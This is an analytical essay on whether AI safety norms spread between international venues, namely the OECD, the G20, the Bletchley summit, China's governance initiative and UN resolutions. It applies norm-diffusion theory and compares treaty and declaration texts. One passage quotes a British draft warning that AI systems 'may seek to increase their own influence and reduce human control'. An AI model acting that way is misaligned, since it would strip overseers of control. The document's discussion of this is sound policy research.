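# Parallel international venues for AI governance and whether safety norms travel between them

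## The venues, and how to tell whether a norm has travelled

International AI governance is the effort by governments, companies and international organisations to agree on how people should build, test, release and use artificial intelligence. No single body runs it. Since 2023 governments have negotiated over AI at the United Nations, in the BRICS group of emerging economies, at the World Internet Conference (WIC) and the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in China, and at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England. Three groups made up mostly of democracies, the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Council of Europe, have their own AI texts.

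The texts from these venues resemble one another. Governments that agree on little else have endorsed AI that is safe, human-centred, transparent and open to poorer countries. Safety norms are shared expectations about how to build, test, release or control AI so that it does not cause serious harm. They may be spreading from one venue to the next, but similar wording is weak evidence of this. Two groups of diplomats can write the same sentence because both copied an older document, because both had the same worry, or because the sentence was vague enough for everyone to sign.

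If norms travel between venues, a commitment won at one summit can reach governments that did not attend; otherwise, advocates have to win it again in every venue. Tallberg, Lundgren and colleagues (2018), who study how norms spread among international organisations, write that adoption by such an organisation turns a norm into law and policy and makes further adoptions more likely.

### Who meets where

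| Venue | Who convenes it | Who may take part | What it produces | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | A new host each time: Britain (2023), South Korea with Britain (2024), France with India (2025), India (2026), Switzerland (2027) | Governments, companies and experts whom the host invites | Declarations, company pledges | No |
| United Nations | Member states, through the General Assembly and agencies such as UNESCO | All member states | Resolutions, recommendations, new expert and diplomatic bodies | No |
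| G7 Hiroshima Process | The G7, at first under Japan's 2023 presidency | G7 members and the EU; other states may join a Friends Group | Guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers | No |
| OECD | Standing organisation in Paris | 38 member states; others may adhere to its AI text | A Recommendation | Politically, not legally |
| Council of Europe | Standing human rights organisation in Strasbourg | Its 46 members, and some states from outside Europe | A treaty | Yes, for parties, once in force |
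| BRICS | A member state that chairs for one year | Members and invited partners | Leaders' declarations and statements | No |
| WIC | Beijing-based organisation that holds the yearly Wuzhen Summit | Companies, institutions and individuals, with officials as guests | Reports, initiatives | No |
| WAIC | Chinese national and Shanghai authorities | Governments, companies and experts by invitation | Conference declarations, action plans | No |
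| WAICO, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | States, on China's proposal; seat in Shanghai | States that join its founding agreement, which 29 signed in July 2026 | The founding agreement | The agreement, for states that join |

Very little in the table is law. The clearest exception is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the first signatories included Britain, Israel, the United States and the European Union, according to Irish Tech News in *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the convention. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced, and when Albania signed a month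 later, the Council of Europe put the number of signatories at 21. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe members, and in June 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database still listed no date of entry into force for the EU. China, India and Brazil have no part in the treaty so far.

The G7 Hiroshima Process has less legal force and deals more directly with the technology. Japan launched it in May 2023, and on 30 October that year the G7 published eleven guiding principles and a matching code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Under the code, developers should identify and reduce risks before and after release, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and protect their models from theft. The G7 presented these texts as building on the OECD's 2019 principles, and the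 OECD now runs the scheme through which companies report on how they apply the code. The code is voluntary, and AlgeriaTech counts the process among the many frameworks that create no legal duties for states.

The summit series is only loosely Western-led, although commentators often describe it that way and contrast it with the Chinese venues. The British government started it, but China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the first summit's statement. South Korea hosted the second summit, and India co-chaired the third and hosted the fourth in the same year that it chaired BRICS. The series has no permanent membership or secretariat through which a Western bloc could steer it, so each host has wide freedom over the guest list and the agenda. "Chinese-led" is a more accurate label for WIC and WAIC, because Chinese authorities convene every edition. Western companies and scientists also take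 part in them, and some of the same people attend the summits.

### What it means for a norm to spread

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", a definition that scholars of international relations broadly accept. Much of the later research starts from this article. A norm differs from a habit or a bargain because it carries a sense of "ought", so people who break it expect disapproval. They therefore tend to justify themselves, and their justifications are evidence that the norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the American decision to keep using land mines in South Korea. Officials in Washington explained at length why they had to, which would have been unnecessary without an emerging norm against mines.

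In their account, a successful norm goes through a life cycle. Committed individuals and groups, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade a few states. Once a critical mass has accepted the norm, others follow in a "cascade", because of pressure to conform, a wish for legitimacy, or their leaders' self-esteem. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. The turning point rarely comes before about a third of all states have accepted the norm. Twenty states gave women the vote in the 80-odd years to 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next 20 years.

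The suffrage history also shows why we cannot tell from outcomes alone how a norm spread. Finnemore and Sikkink report that before 1930 no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. Afterwards, countries adopted it without such pressure, under influence from abroad. A law passed in 1920 and a law passed in 1940 might therefore have similar wording but quite different causes. Norm diffusion is the spread of a norm from the actors or venue that first held it to others, *because* the first held it, and only the later laws clearly fit that definition.

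One-third of today's UN membership is about 64 states, far more than have joined either the Council of Europe's convention or WAICO. Finnemore and Sikkink also point to "critical states", without which a norm cannot achieve its purpose, so the number of states alone can mislead. For land mines, these included the countries that made them, so it mattered that France and Britain came to support the norm in 1997. By the same reasoning, a norm about testing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) depends heavily on the United States and China, where the leading developers are, and a hundred signatures from countries with no such developers would not make up for the absence of those two countries.

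For our purposes, the life-cycle account focuses too heavily on the people doing the persuading. Acharya (2004), in *How Ideas Spread*, looked instead at the receivers. He objected to a literature that set good universal norms against bad local beliefs. He argued that local actors usually rework an outside idea until it fits what they already believe, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it, and he called this process localisation. They tend to choose ideas that will strengthen their existing institutions and discard whatever would threaten them.

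Acharya's evidence comes from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which faced two imported proposals in the 1990s. One was "common security", an idea from Cold War Europe that advocates in Asia recast as "cooperative security". ASEAN accepted it after some argument, began formal security talks among its members, and took the central role in a new security forum for the wider Asia-Pacific. The other proposal, "flexible engagement", would have let members involve themselves in one another's internal problems. It conflicted with ASEAN's rule of non-interference and produced only a few weak policy tools. Both ideas had backers, but local leaders could fit only the first to beliefs they already held and make those beliefs more attractive in the process.

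If AI is similar, safety norms should travel more easily when a receiving government can link them to sovereignty or development, and less easily when they would open its companies or agencies to foreign inspection. This prediction still needs to be checked against the cases, and it applies to Washington as much as to Beijing or Brasília.

Acharya later described a different response in *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders*, in which weaker states write their own rules to protect their autonomy from dominance or neglect by stronger ones. A Western text might therefore lead sponsors in a developing-country venue to write a new text that borrows nothing from it, because they are reacting to having been left out.

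### Overlapping institutions and rival ones

A second body of research examines why governments use so many venues. Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, studied who controls seeds and genetic material and found the rules scattered across at least five sets of international arrangements, including the World Trade Organization (WTO), the UN's food agency and the biodiversity convention. They called this a regime complex, "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". Because the institutions are nonhierarchical, an agreement in one forum does not automatically extend to another or overrule what another has decided.

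They expected two kinds of behaviour in such a setting, and both bear on AI. Governments will go forum shopping, looking for the venue most likely to give them the result they want. And because nobody can keep detailed rules consistent across many separate negotiations, diplomats will often settle on broad language that allows several readings and leave its meaning to be worked out later. Similar texts may therefore not show that a norm has travelled. Two venues may both endorse "safe and trustworthy AI" because the phrase commits nobody to anything that another venue might contradict.

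Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, treat overlapping institutions as rivals only when three conditions hold: an established institution has a mission and rules; a dissatisfied coalition shifts its efforts to a different institution, old or new; and the rules or practices of that institution conflict with the established ones or significantly modify them. They call it regime shifting when the coalition moves to an existing body, and competitive regime creation when it founds a new one.

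Rich countries have used both strategies. In the 1980s the United States and its allies could not get stronger patent rules through the World Intellectual Property Organization, where every country has one vote and developing countries wanted weaker rules. They moved the issue to the world trade negotiations, where they could tie it to market access, and got the agreement they wanted in 1994. Donor governments, international agencies and private foundations also set up new health funds that competed with the World Health Organization, so building a venue to suit one's own interests is not unique to China or the West.

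It is less clear whether AI governance meets Morse and Keohane's conditions. Those conditions require an established institution with rules to challenge, and most of the candidates in AI are young, voluntary and vague. A new headquarters does not show whether WAICO will rival the summit series or UN bodies, or will mostly do work that others have neglected, such as training officials.

### Five tests

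These theories suggest what to look for when a commitment, an institution or a way of framing the problem seems to have moved between venues. Five tests follow from them:

1. Order in time. The supposed source has to come before the supposed copy. Publication dates are only a first approximation, since drafts circulate among delegations for months and organisations revise their texts afterwards.
2. Likeness in specific content. Shared words such as "responsible" or "human-centred" count for little. An unusual provision, a definition or a list in the same order counts for much more.
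3. A traceable carrier. Some person, company, document or organisation should connect the venues: a government that chaired one and drafted in the other, an expert who advised both, a footnote.
4. No better explanation from a common source. If both venues could have drawn on an earlier text, or were responding to the same event, the likeness between them is poor evidence that either influenced the other.
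5. Changed conduct. A government or company should do something that it was not doing before and that it would probably not have done without the norm.

The conduct test differs somewhat from the other four. Finnemore and Sikkink kept the existence of a norm separate from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, because otherwise the claim that norms influence states would be true by definition. A norm can thus pass the other four tests, and so have travelled on paper, while nobody acts differently. Behaviour also sometimes precedes the norm, for instance when a company tests its models for commercial reasons and a declaration later endorses the practice.

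Some failures also count against the claim more than others. If the dates are in the wrong order, the claim is in serious doubt. A missing carrier usually leaves the claim unresolved, because most negotiating records are closed and the link may exist but be hidden. Localisation can make the likeness test harder to pass, because the more thoroughly a government has reworked an idea, the less the result will look like the original. The claim then depends more on finding the carrier.

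Other fields do offer complete evidence that a norm has travelled. Morse and Keohane describe the UN Security Council's list of terrorism suspects, whose assets every member state had to freeze. People on the list had no real way to appeal, and in 2002 Sweden failed to have three of its citizens removed. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that applied the sanctions to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi national, because he had been denied a defence and a legal remedy. The Security Council created an ombudsperson to receive appeals in December 2009. In 2011 it strengthened the office by letting a recommendation to remove a name stand unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejected it. By 2013 the process had cleared 26 people and turned down three. The dates fit, the content is specific, the court's power over EU sanctions connects its ruling to the Council's reforms,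 and people got their assets back. Few claims about AI norms come close to this standard, partly because no court enforces those norms.

### A worked example: from the OECD to the G20

The fastest well-documented spread of an AI norm from one venue to another took 18 days. On 22 May 2019 ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five principles for trustworthy AI (inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability) and five recommendations for national policy. All 36 countries then in the OECD signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, AIhub reported in *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South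 Africa did not sign up.

Those six countries do belong to the G20, whose trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June. AI was on the G20's agenda for the first time, and on the opening day The Japan Times (2019) still treated it as uncertain whether the ministers could agree on the OECD's principles. The ministers did agree, and in their statement (G20, 2019) they committed themselves to a human-centred approach "guided by the G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI" and attached the principles as an annex.

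The tests are easy to apply here. The OECD text came first, and whole paragraphs of the two texts are alike, down to details such as the "capacity for human determination" that AI systems should preserve. The carriers include Japan, which belonged to the OECD and chaired the G20 that year, and OECD staff, who contributed to the G20's digital work. A footnote to the G20 annex (2019) names the OECD as the origin, so there is no need to look for a common source.

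Even so, the norm changed as it moved from the OECD to the G20. OECD adherents recommended both halves of the document to themselves. The G20 ministers "supported" the five principles but only "took note of" the policy recommendations, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without committing to them. They also described the whole annex as non-binding, and their covering statement stressed capacity-building (help with skills, computing power, data and institutions) and the inclusion of developing countries. These changes are a mild form of localisation. A year later, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, the ministers supported both halves, and each government promised to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", according to the text that Eye of Riyadh published.

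The evidence that the principles changed conduct is weak. G20 ministers under the Saudi presidency compiled examples of national AI policies, but a list of policies does not show that the principles caused any of them. The OECD concluded in a 2024 review that governments were implementing the Recommendation and that it was a useful reference for national policymaking. However, the review covered the adherents, and the OECD was assessing its own work. It is well established that the six G20 members outside the OECD text adopted the principles on paper, but not that they changed their behaviour. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia all accepted the annex's line that AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", which gives a sense of the distance between adoption and conduct.

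### The shared stock of 2019 and 2021

This early success makes it harder to prove that norms travelled later. By mid-2019 the United States and China had both endorsed AI that is human-centred, transparent, robust, safe and accountable. When those words appear in a summit declaration or a Chinese initiative four years later, the simplest explanation is that each side was repeating what it had already agreed to.

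Computer Weekly, in *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (2021), reported a second, wider agreement in which all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a common text on AI. China and Britain were among them. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time, so of the two texts, only the earlier G20 principles had both American and Chinese agreement when they were adopted.

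On several subjects, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is more specific than the G20 principles. It says that humans should have the final say where a decision is hard to reverse or lives are at stake, and that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It allows states to regulate data that people produce in their territory or send through it, within the limits of international law and the right to privacy. It also gives the most technologically advanced countries a "responsibility of solidarity" towards the least advanced. States apply the Recommendation voluntarily, which many of them stressed during the negotiations, according to Global Partners Digital's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021).

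A later text that calls for human control, data sovereignty or help for poorer countries may therefore not have been influenced by a rival venue. Showing such influence would require either a provision more specific than anything in the 2019 and 2021 texts, or evidence that a particular person brought the idea from one venue to the other.

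## China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration, 2023

Two founding texts on AI governance appeared two weeks apart in the autumn of 2023. On 18 October, President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering for countries in China's overseas investment programme. On 1 November, the first day of the AI Safety Summit in England, the UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The European Union and 28 countries, including China, agreed to it.

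The Initiative was China's own proposal, so China could word it as it liked, while the Declaration had to be acceptable to the United States, China, the European Union and India. The two documents also had different audiences. China's ambassador to the United Nations asked the Secretary-General to circulate the Initiative as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*), which put it before the many governments that Britain had not invited to the Bletchley summit.

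### How China came to be at Bletchley Park

The British government at first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", which would have excluded China, according to a Financial Times report reposted by Today in the Markets. In GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, some specialists saw reason to involve China early because its policy on advanced AI was still taking shape and might soon lose its "plasticity". Others worried that a Chinese delegation would put off other participants, increase discord and make some subjects harder to discuss freely.

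Foreign Secretary James Cleverly confirmed in September that Britain had invited China to its AI summit. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. Ministers gave the same reason on 17 October in a written answer to an MP's question about national security, *China: National Security* (UK Parliament, 2023).

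Many in the governing Conservative Party were unconvinced by the case for inviting China. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports that Truss, a former prime minister, asked her successor Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's stance smelled of appeasement. Bob Seely, an MP who had pressed for a tougher line on Beijing, nevertheless supported the invitation. He accepted that China might watch what others were doing and then go its own way, but he thought it wrong to exclude the country before talks began. Sunak replied that any serious AI strategy had to include an attempt to engage all the leading AI powers.

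Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) described an expectation that Britain would follow the US approach to China more closely. It advised Sunak's government to win over doubters among Britain's allies as well as at home.

Chinese commentators had the opposite complaint after press reports in September suggested that Sunak might keep Chinese officials out of half the summit. The state-run China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) blamed "anti-China forces" in London politics. In a Global Times interview, the Chinese security scholar Qin An accused the "like-minded" countries of following the United States in forming a "small circle" of core allies.

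A compromise followed, which Britain preferred not to advertise. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session on 1 November and shared the stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. On the second day Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph, and Britain did not list China among the participants. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that the ministry in Beijing then announced that Wu had been in that day's ministerial meeting. Asked about China, Sunak said that some people had opposed the invitation and others had predicted that no agreement was possible, and that "both were wrong." The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later judged the invitation politically difficult but correct.

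### The two texts side by side

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) on 20 October. It is about as long as the Declaration and covers many of the same subjects.

| Subject | Global AI Governance Initiative | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI that "always remains under human control" | "appropriate human oversight"; concern about "unintended issues of control" |
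| Testing and assessment | "a testing and assessment system" | "systems for safety testing", "evaluations" and "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| Risk levels | "tiered and category-based management" | "classifications and categorisations of risk", where appropriate |
| Malicious use | Misuse by terrorists, "extreme forces" and organised criminals | "intentional misuse", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology |
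| International cooperation | UN discussions on "an international institution to govern AI" | "existing international fora", a research network and further summits |
| Developing countries | More "representation and voice", equal rules, assistance | "AI capacity building" and "bridging the digital divide" |

China's initiative is blunter about human control than the Bletchley Declaration. It makes control an absolute duty of the organisations that research and develop AI, but does not explain how they might lose it. The Bletchley signatories offered a partial explanation by saying that nobody fully understands what the most capable models can do, so their behaviour is hard to predict. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm"* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quotes an earlier British draft, dated 16 October, that went further and warned that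 AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final text omits that warning and refers to problems of "alignment with human intent". The drafting record is not public, so we do not know which delegation wanted the change.

Both documents call for testing, but neither includes the details needed to enforce it, such as who should do the testing, what standard a system has to meet, and what happens if it fails. China proposed tests graded by level of risk. The Bletchley signatories placed most of the burden on the developers of the most capable models, and agreed only that governments "could" classify risks, each according to its own circumstances and laws. The Initiative has a similar reservation, "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", so a government could satisfy either text with whatever grading scheme it already had.

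On malicious use, China listed the people it feared, while the Bletchley signatories listed the fields in which misuse would be most dangerous. A lone student who used a model to help design a pathogen would be a central case for the Declaration but would fit the Initiative only loosely. The Initiative does not mention biological weapons. The only link to them is Zhang's covering letter, which put the document under five agenda items, one of them the Biological Weapons Convention.

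The two documents differ in a similar way on disinformation. The Declaration treats it as a harm that frontier AI may amplify. The Initiative lists it beside interference in other countries' internal affairs, as an offence by one state against another. The Chinese original, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, is sharper here than the English translation. It opposes using an *advantage* in AI technology to manipulate opinion abroad, which points at the leading AI countries, but the English version omits the word "advantage". The Chinese version also requires foreign suppliers of AI to accept the jurisdiction of local law, while the English version asks them only to "strictly abide by" local laws.

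The Bletchley signatories mostly offered developing countries help, while China mostly offered them a larger say. *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, reported that Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others had announced £80 million for AI projects with African innovators and institutions. China's Initiative also calls for assistance but names no sum. Its promise of "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" probably had more appeal for governments that had no seat at Bletchley Park. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda attended, but most developing countries did not, nor did Russia and South Africa, two of the five countries then in BRICS. A commentary on an LSE blog criticized the limited attendance during the week of the summit and noted that China was already engaging non-Western countries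 on AI governance.

### What only one of them contains

The texts differ most on the idea of frontier AI, which the Declaration defines as highly capable general-purpose models, along with some narrower systems, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Its signatories accepted that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental. They said developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities.

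The Initiative treats AI as a single field and addresses all developers alike. A company training the world's most powerful model therefore has the same duties as one making photo-sorting software, unless a future system of risk levels separates them. The Initiative refers to "unpredictable risks" but does not indicate their scale.

The two documents also differ on rights. The Declaration mentions human rights three times, while the Initiative never uses the term and refers instead to "the rights and interests of humanity", although it lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values.

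China, for its part, included a set of demands about relations between states that are missing from the Declaration:

- Suppliers of AI products and services should respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to.
- All countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have "equal rights to develop and use AI".
- Nobody should obstruct another country's AI development by "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups".
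- Nobody should disrupt the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".
- Developers should make AI technologies publicly available on open-source terms.
- All countries, "especially major countries", should be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI.

"Unilateral coercive measures" is a standard term in Chinese diplomacy for sanctions and export controls that a state imposes without UN approval. On 17 October, the day before Xi's announcement, the US Department of Commerce tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chatham House read the clause as an apparent reference to the American controls. That is surely right, although Beijing probably drafted the clause before the limits were tightened. Washington had imposed the original rules a year earlier, so China already had this grievance.

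The military clause is unusual because it also places a demand on China. Bletchley's organisers had limited the summit to civilian AI, and governments discussed military uses in separate talks.

Most of the other demands fit Acharya's idea of norm subsidiarity, but imperfectly, because the idea concerns weaker states and China is one of the two strongest AI powers. China combined its own complaint about chips with poorer countries' complaint about exclusion. The two overlap, since a country with no chip industry also has reason to fear export controls, but a small state might not have put the supply chain at the centre.

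### Copying, common source or parallel invention?

The dates make copying in either direction unlikely. The British draft of 16 October included frontier risk, catastrophic harm and the special responsibility of developers two days before Xi spoke, so these ideas cannot have come from the Initiative. Chinese officials might have seen the draft, which Britain circulated to attendees, but two days is little time to rework a text for a head of state, and the Initiative contains none of the draft's distinctive ideas.

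There is still a slim chance that the Initiative influenced the Declaration's wording. British officials hoped to settle the text by 25 October, a week after the Initiative came out, and the passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted did change before publication. "Dangerous" capabilities became "harmful" or "significant" ones. The final text also describes the capabilities of frontier AI as "hard to predict", which the draft sentence did not. On 18 October China's foreign ministry had used nearly the same words about AI's risks in its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). This is the closest thing to evidence of Chinese influence on the Declaration, but the phrase is too ordinary to prove it, and any of the delegations could have asked for it.

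The Chinese delegation openly promoted the Initiative at the Bletchley Park summit, according to the Xinhua report in CGTN's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). At the opening session, Wu called for a testing system based on risk levels and for AI that always remains under human control, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Coulter, Sandle and James reported that Wu also asked for open-source release and asserted every country's equal right to develop AI. All of this comes almost word for word from the Initiative, but China's demands on open source, sovereignty and equal rights did not get into the Declaration.

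A common source explains much of the remaining similarity. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* dismissed the Declaration as no advance on UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation or the OECD principles. This is fair for the general principles, which China had already accepted in 2019 and 2021. It is less fair for the passages on frontier AI, which go beyond the older texts, but the Initiative doesn't share those passages, so they are not evidence of diffusion between the two. The Initiative also has Chinese precursors, such as the Chinese government's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper*, which in February 2023 called for international AI governance norms with broad participation.

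Risk levels are a harder case, because sorting AI systems by risk is more specific than calling for fairness. The most likely explanation is that each side arrived at a tiered system independently, drawing on rules closer to home. The European Union's 2021 proposal for an AI law graded AI uses by risk, and Milligan and Deutsch reported that the EU wanted the summit's approach to fit its own legislation. China's 2021 Data Security Law had already required officials to sort data by category and grade.

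The Initiative's and the Declaration's shared concern with human control may have come from scientists. On 26 October, several Chinese academics, including the prominent computer scientist Andrew Yao, joined foreign colleagues in a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quoted Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who suspected that the Chinese signatories had cleared the paper with officials first. The paper appeared too late to have influenced the Initiative, but it shows that researchers in both countries were already working together on the dangers of advanced AI. They could have advised both governments without leaving a record. The two governments could also have reached the same concern independently, since ChatGPT's release in November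 2022 had made those dangers a public worry almost everywhere.

### What China's signature committed it to

The Declaration placed no legal obligations on China. It has no ratification procedure, deadlines or reporting requirements, and it ends with a list of the countries "represented" at the summit. The signatories resolved to identify risks together, support a network for research on frontier AI safety, and meet again in 2024. Each would build its own policies, and they recognised that "our approaches may differ". No government had to test a model or restrain a company. Truss's prediction that China would not keep its word is therefore almost impossible to check, because the Declaration contains so little that a government could break.

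The signature mattered more politically. By signing, China accepted three claims that it had left out of its own text two weeks earlier: that the most advanced models might cause catastrophic harm, that people might lose control of them, and that their developers carry a special responsibility. Chinese officials who later wanted to use this language could cite a document their government had already accepted. If the same ideas appear in later Chinese texts, Bletchley is one plausible source, and joint work by Chinese and Western scientists is another.

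The limits of the agreement showed the next day, when a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies agreed on a plan to test frontier models before and after release. The companies also accepted independent evaluation of their next models. According to the Lowy Institute, the governments were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Britain and the EU. China had called for testing in its Initiative but did not back the testing plan, and its science ministry declined to tell Reuters why. Its absence does not establish that it wanted testing only on paper, because it is unclear whether Britain seriously sought Chinese support. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden had said the day before that it might not be appropriate for China to join some of the sessions. India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates were not on the list either.

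Observers disagreed about whether this could lead to anything more. In Henshall's article, Drexel argued that the United States had declared something close to economic war on China over AI, and that American diplomats saw Beijing as putting its rivalry with Washington ahead of common problems such as climate change. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, while their relations were poor. His example shows that hostile states can still reach a narrow agreement, but the treaty had specific obligations and inspectors, which the Bletchley Declaration lacked.

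Scientific work offered China the most practical way to participate. All the countries present welcomed a "State of the Science" report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries. This became the International AI Safety Report.

Chinese officials promoted the Initiative at home and abroad. At a meeting of the national cybersecurity standards committee in the same week as the summit, Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed it as a guiding framework for developing standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. On 11 November, China's ambassador in London wrote about the summit in The Times. The article, which the foreign ministry republished in *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023), goes through the Initiative's 11 proposals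 but does not mention the Declaration. Two years later, China was still submitting the Initiative to UN bodies, together with newer Chinese texts, as in UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025).

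## Two UN General Assembly resolutions of 2024, one led by the United States and one by China

All 193 member states have a seat and a vote in the UN General Assembly, whereas Britain chose who attended the Bletchley Park summit. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, a US-led text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and on 1 July it adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese-led text on AI capacity-building. Both are non-binding recommendations.

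The spread of capacity-building, the development norm in the Chinese-led resolution, can serve as a baseline for judging how well safety norms have spread. Conditions favoured capacity-building, because most UN members stand to gain from it and China has promoted it steadily.

### Sponsors, and adoption without a vote

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) had 55 sponsors when it was circulated as a draft on 11 March. Besides the United States and its allies, they included Kenya, Morocco, Zambia and the BRICS members Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. American diplomats had consulted more than 120 countries on the text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. When the resolution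 was adopted, it had more than 110 sponsors, "including, at the last minute, China", as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported.

In July the roles were reversed, with China leading and the United States co-sponsoring. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, presented the draft on behalf of a group that included Algeria, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Ethiopia and Indonesia. China Daily reported that the draft ended up with more than 140 sponsors and called the United States a last-minute addition.

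Each power therefore seems to have sponsored the other's resolution, but the evidence for both late sponsorships comes from press reports. The UN printed the March draft before China joined, with a footnote referring readers to the official record of the meeting for later changes, and it published resolution 78/311 without a list of sponsors. Fu's public thanks to the United States for its "positive role" are consistent with the press reports.

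The UN General Assembly's catalogue lists the July resolution, like the March one, as adopted without a vote, meaning that the Assembly's president proposed adoption and no delegation objected or asked for a vote. No government thought it worthwhile to oppose either text in public, but some might have abstained in a vote, disagreed with particular clauses, or had no intention of acting on the resolutions. Sponsorship is a somewhat better sign of support because a government has to ask to be a sponsor, though doing so takes almost no effort.

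The UN does not always reach consensus on AI, however. In November 2026 Russia put a draft on AI governance to the Assembly's economic committee, which approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft was mild, affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI for development. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said that their objections were mainly procedural, and the EU complained that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process before talks on it had begun. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presented the result as a defeat for the West. A divided vote can reflect quarrels over procedure or the sponsor as much as disagreement over AI. The two resolutions of 2024 avoided such a quarrel, partly because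 the United States and China were each willing to let the other's text pass.

### What the clauses ask for

| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI that serves the UN's development goals | Help for developing countries in building and using AI |
| Testing | Evaluation and testing before deployment | Appears only in a list of stages in AI's life cycle |
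| Incidents | Ways for users and outsiders to report faults, misuse and incidents | No clause |
| Human oversight | Review of automated decisions, and redress for people harmed | No clause |
| Human rights | Stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Respect human rights in general |
| Open source | Research its possible role in closing digital divides | Weigh its benefits against its risks |
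| Money | More funding, no sum | More financing, no sum |

The safety measures in the American-led resolution are fairly concrete. Its sixth paragraph has 17 parts. Besides the measures in the table, they cover risk monitoring, the physical security of AI systems, and watermarks or labels for AI-generated content. But the paragraph only "encourages" governments to promote these measures, "where appropriate", in line with their own priorities, so China could sponsor the resolution without changing any domestic rule.

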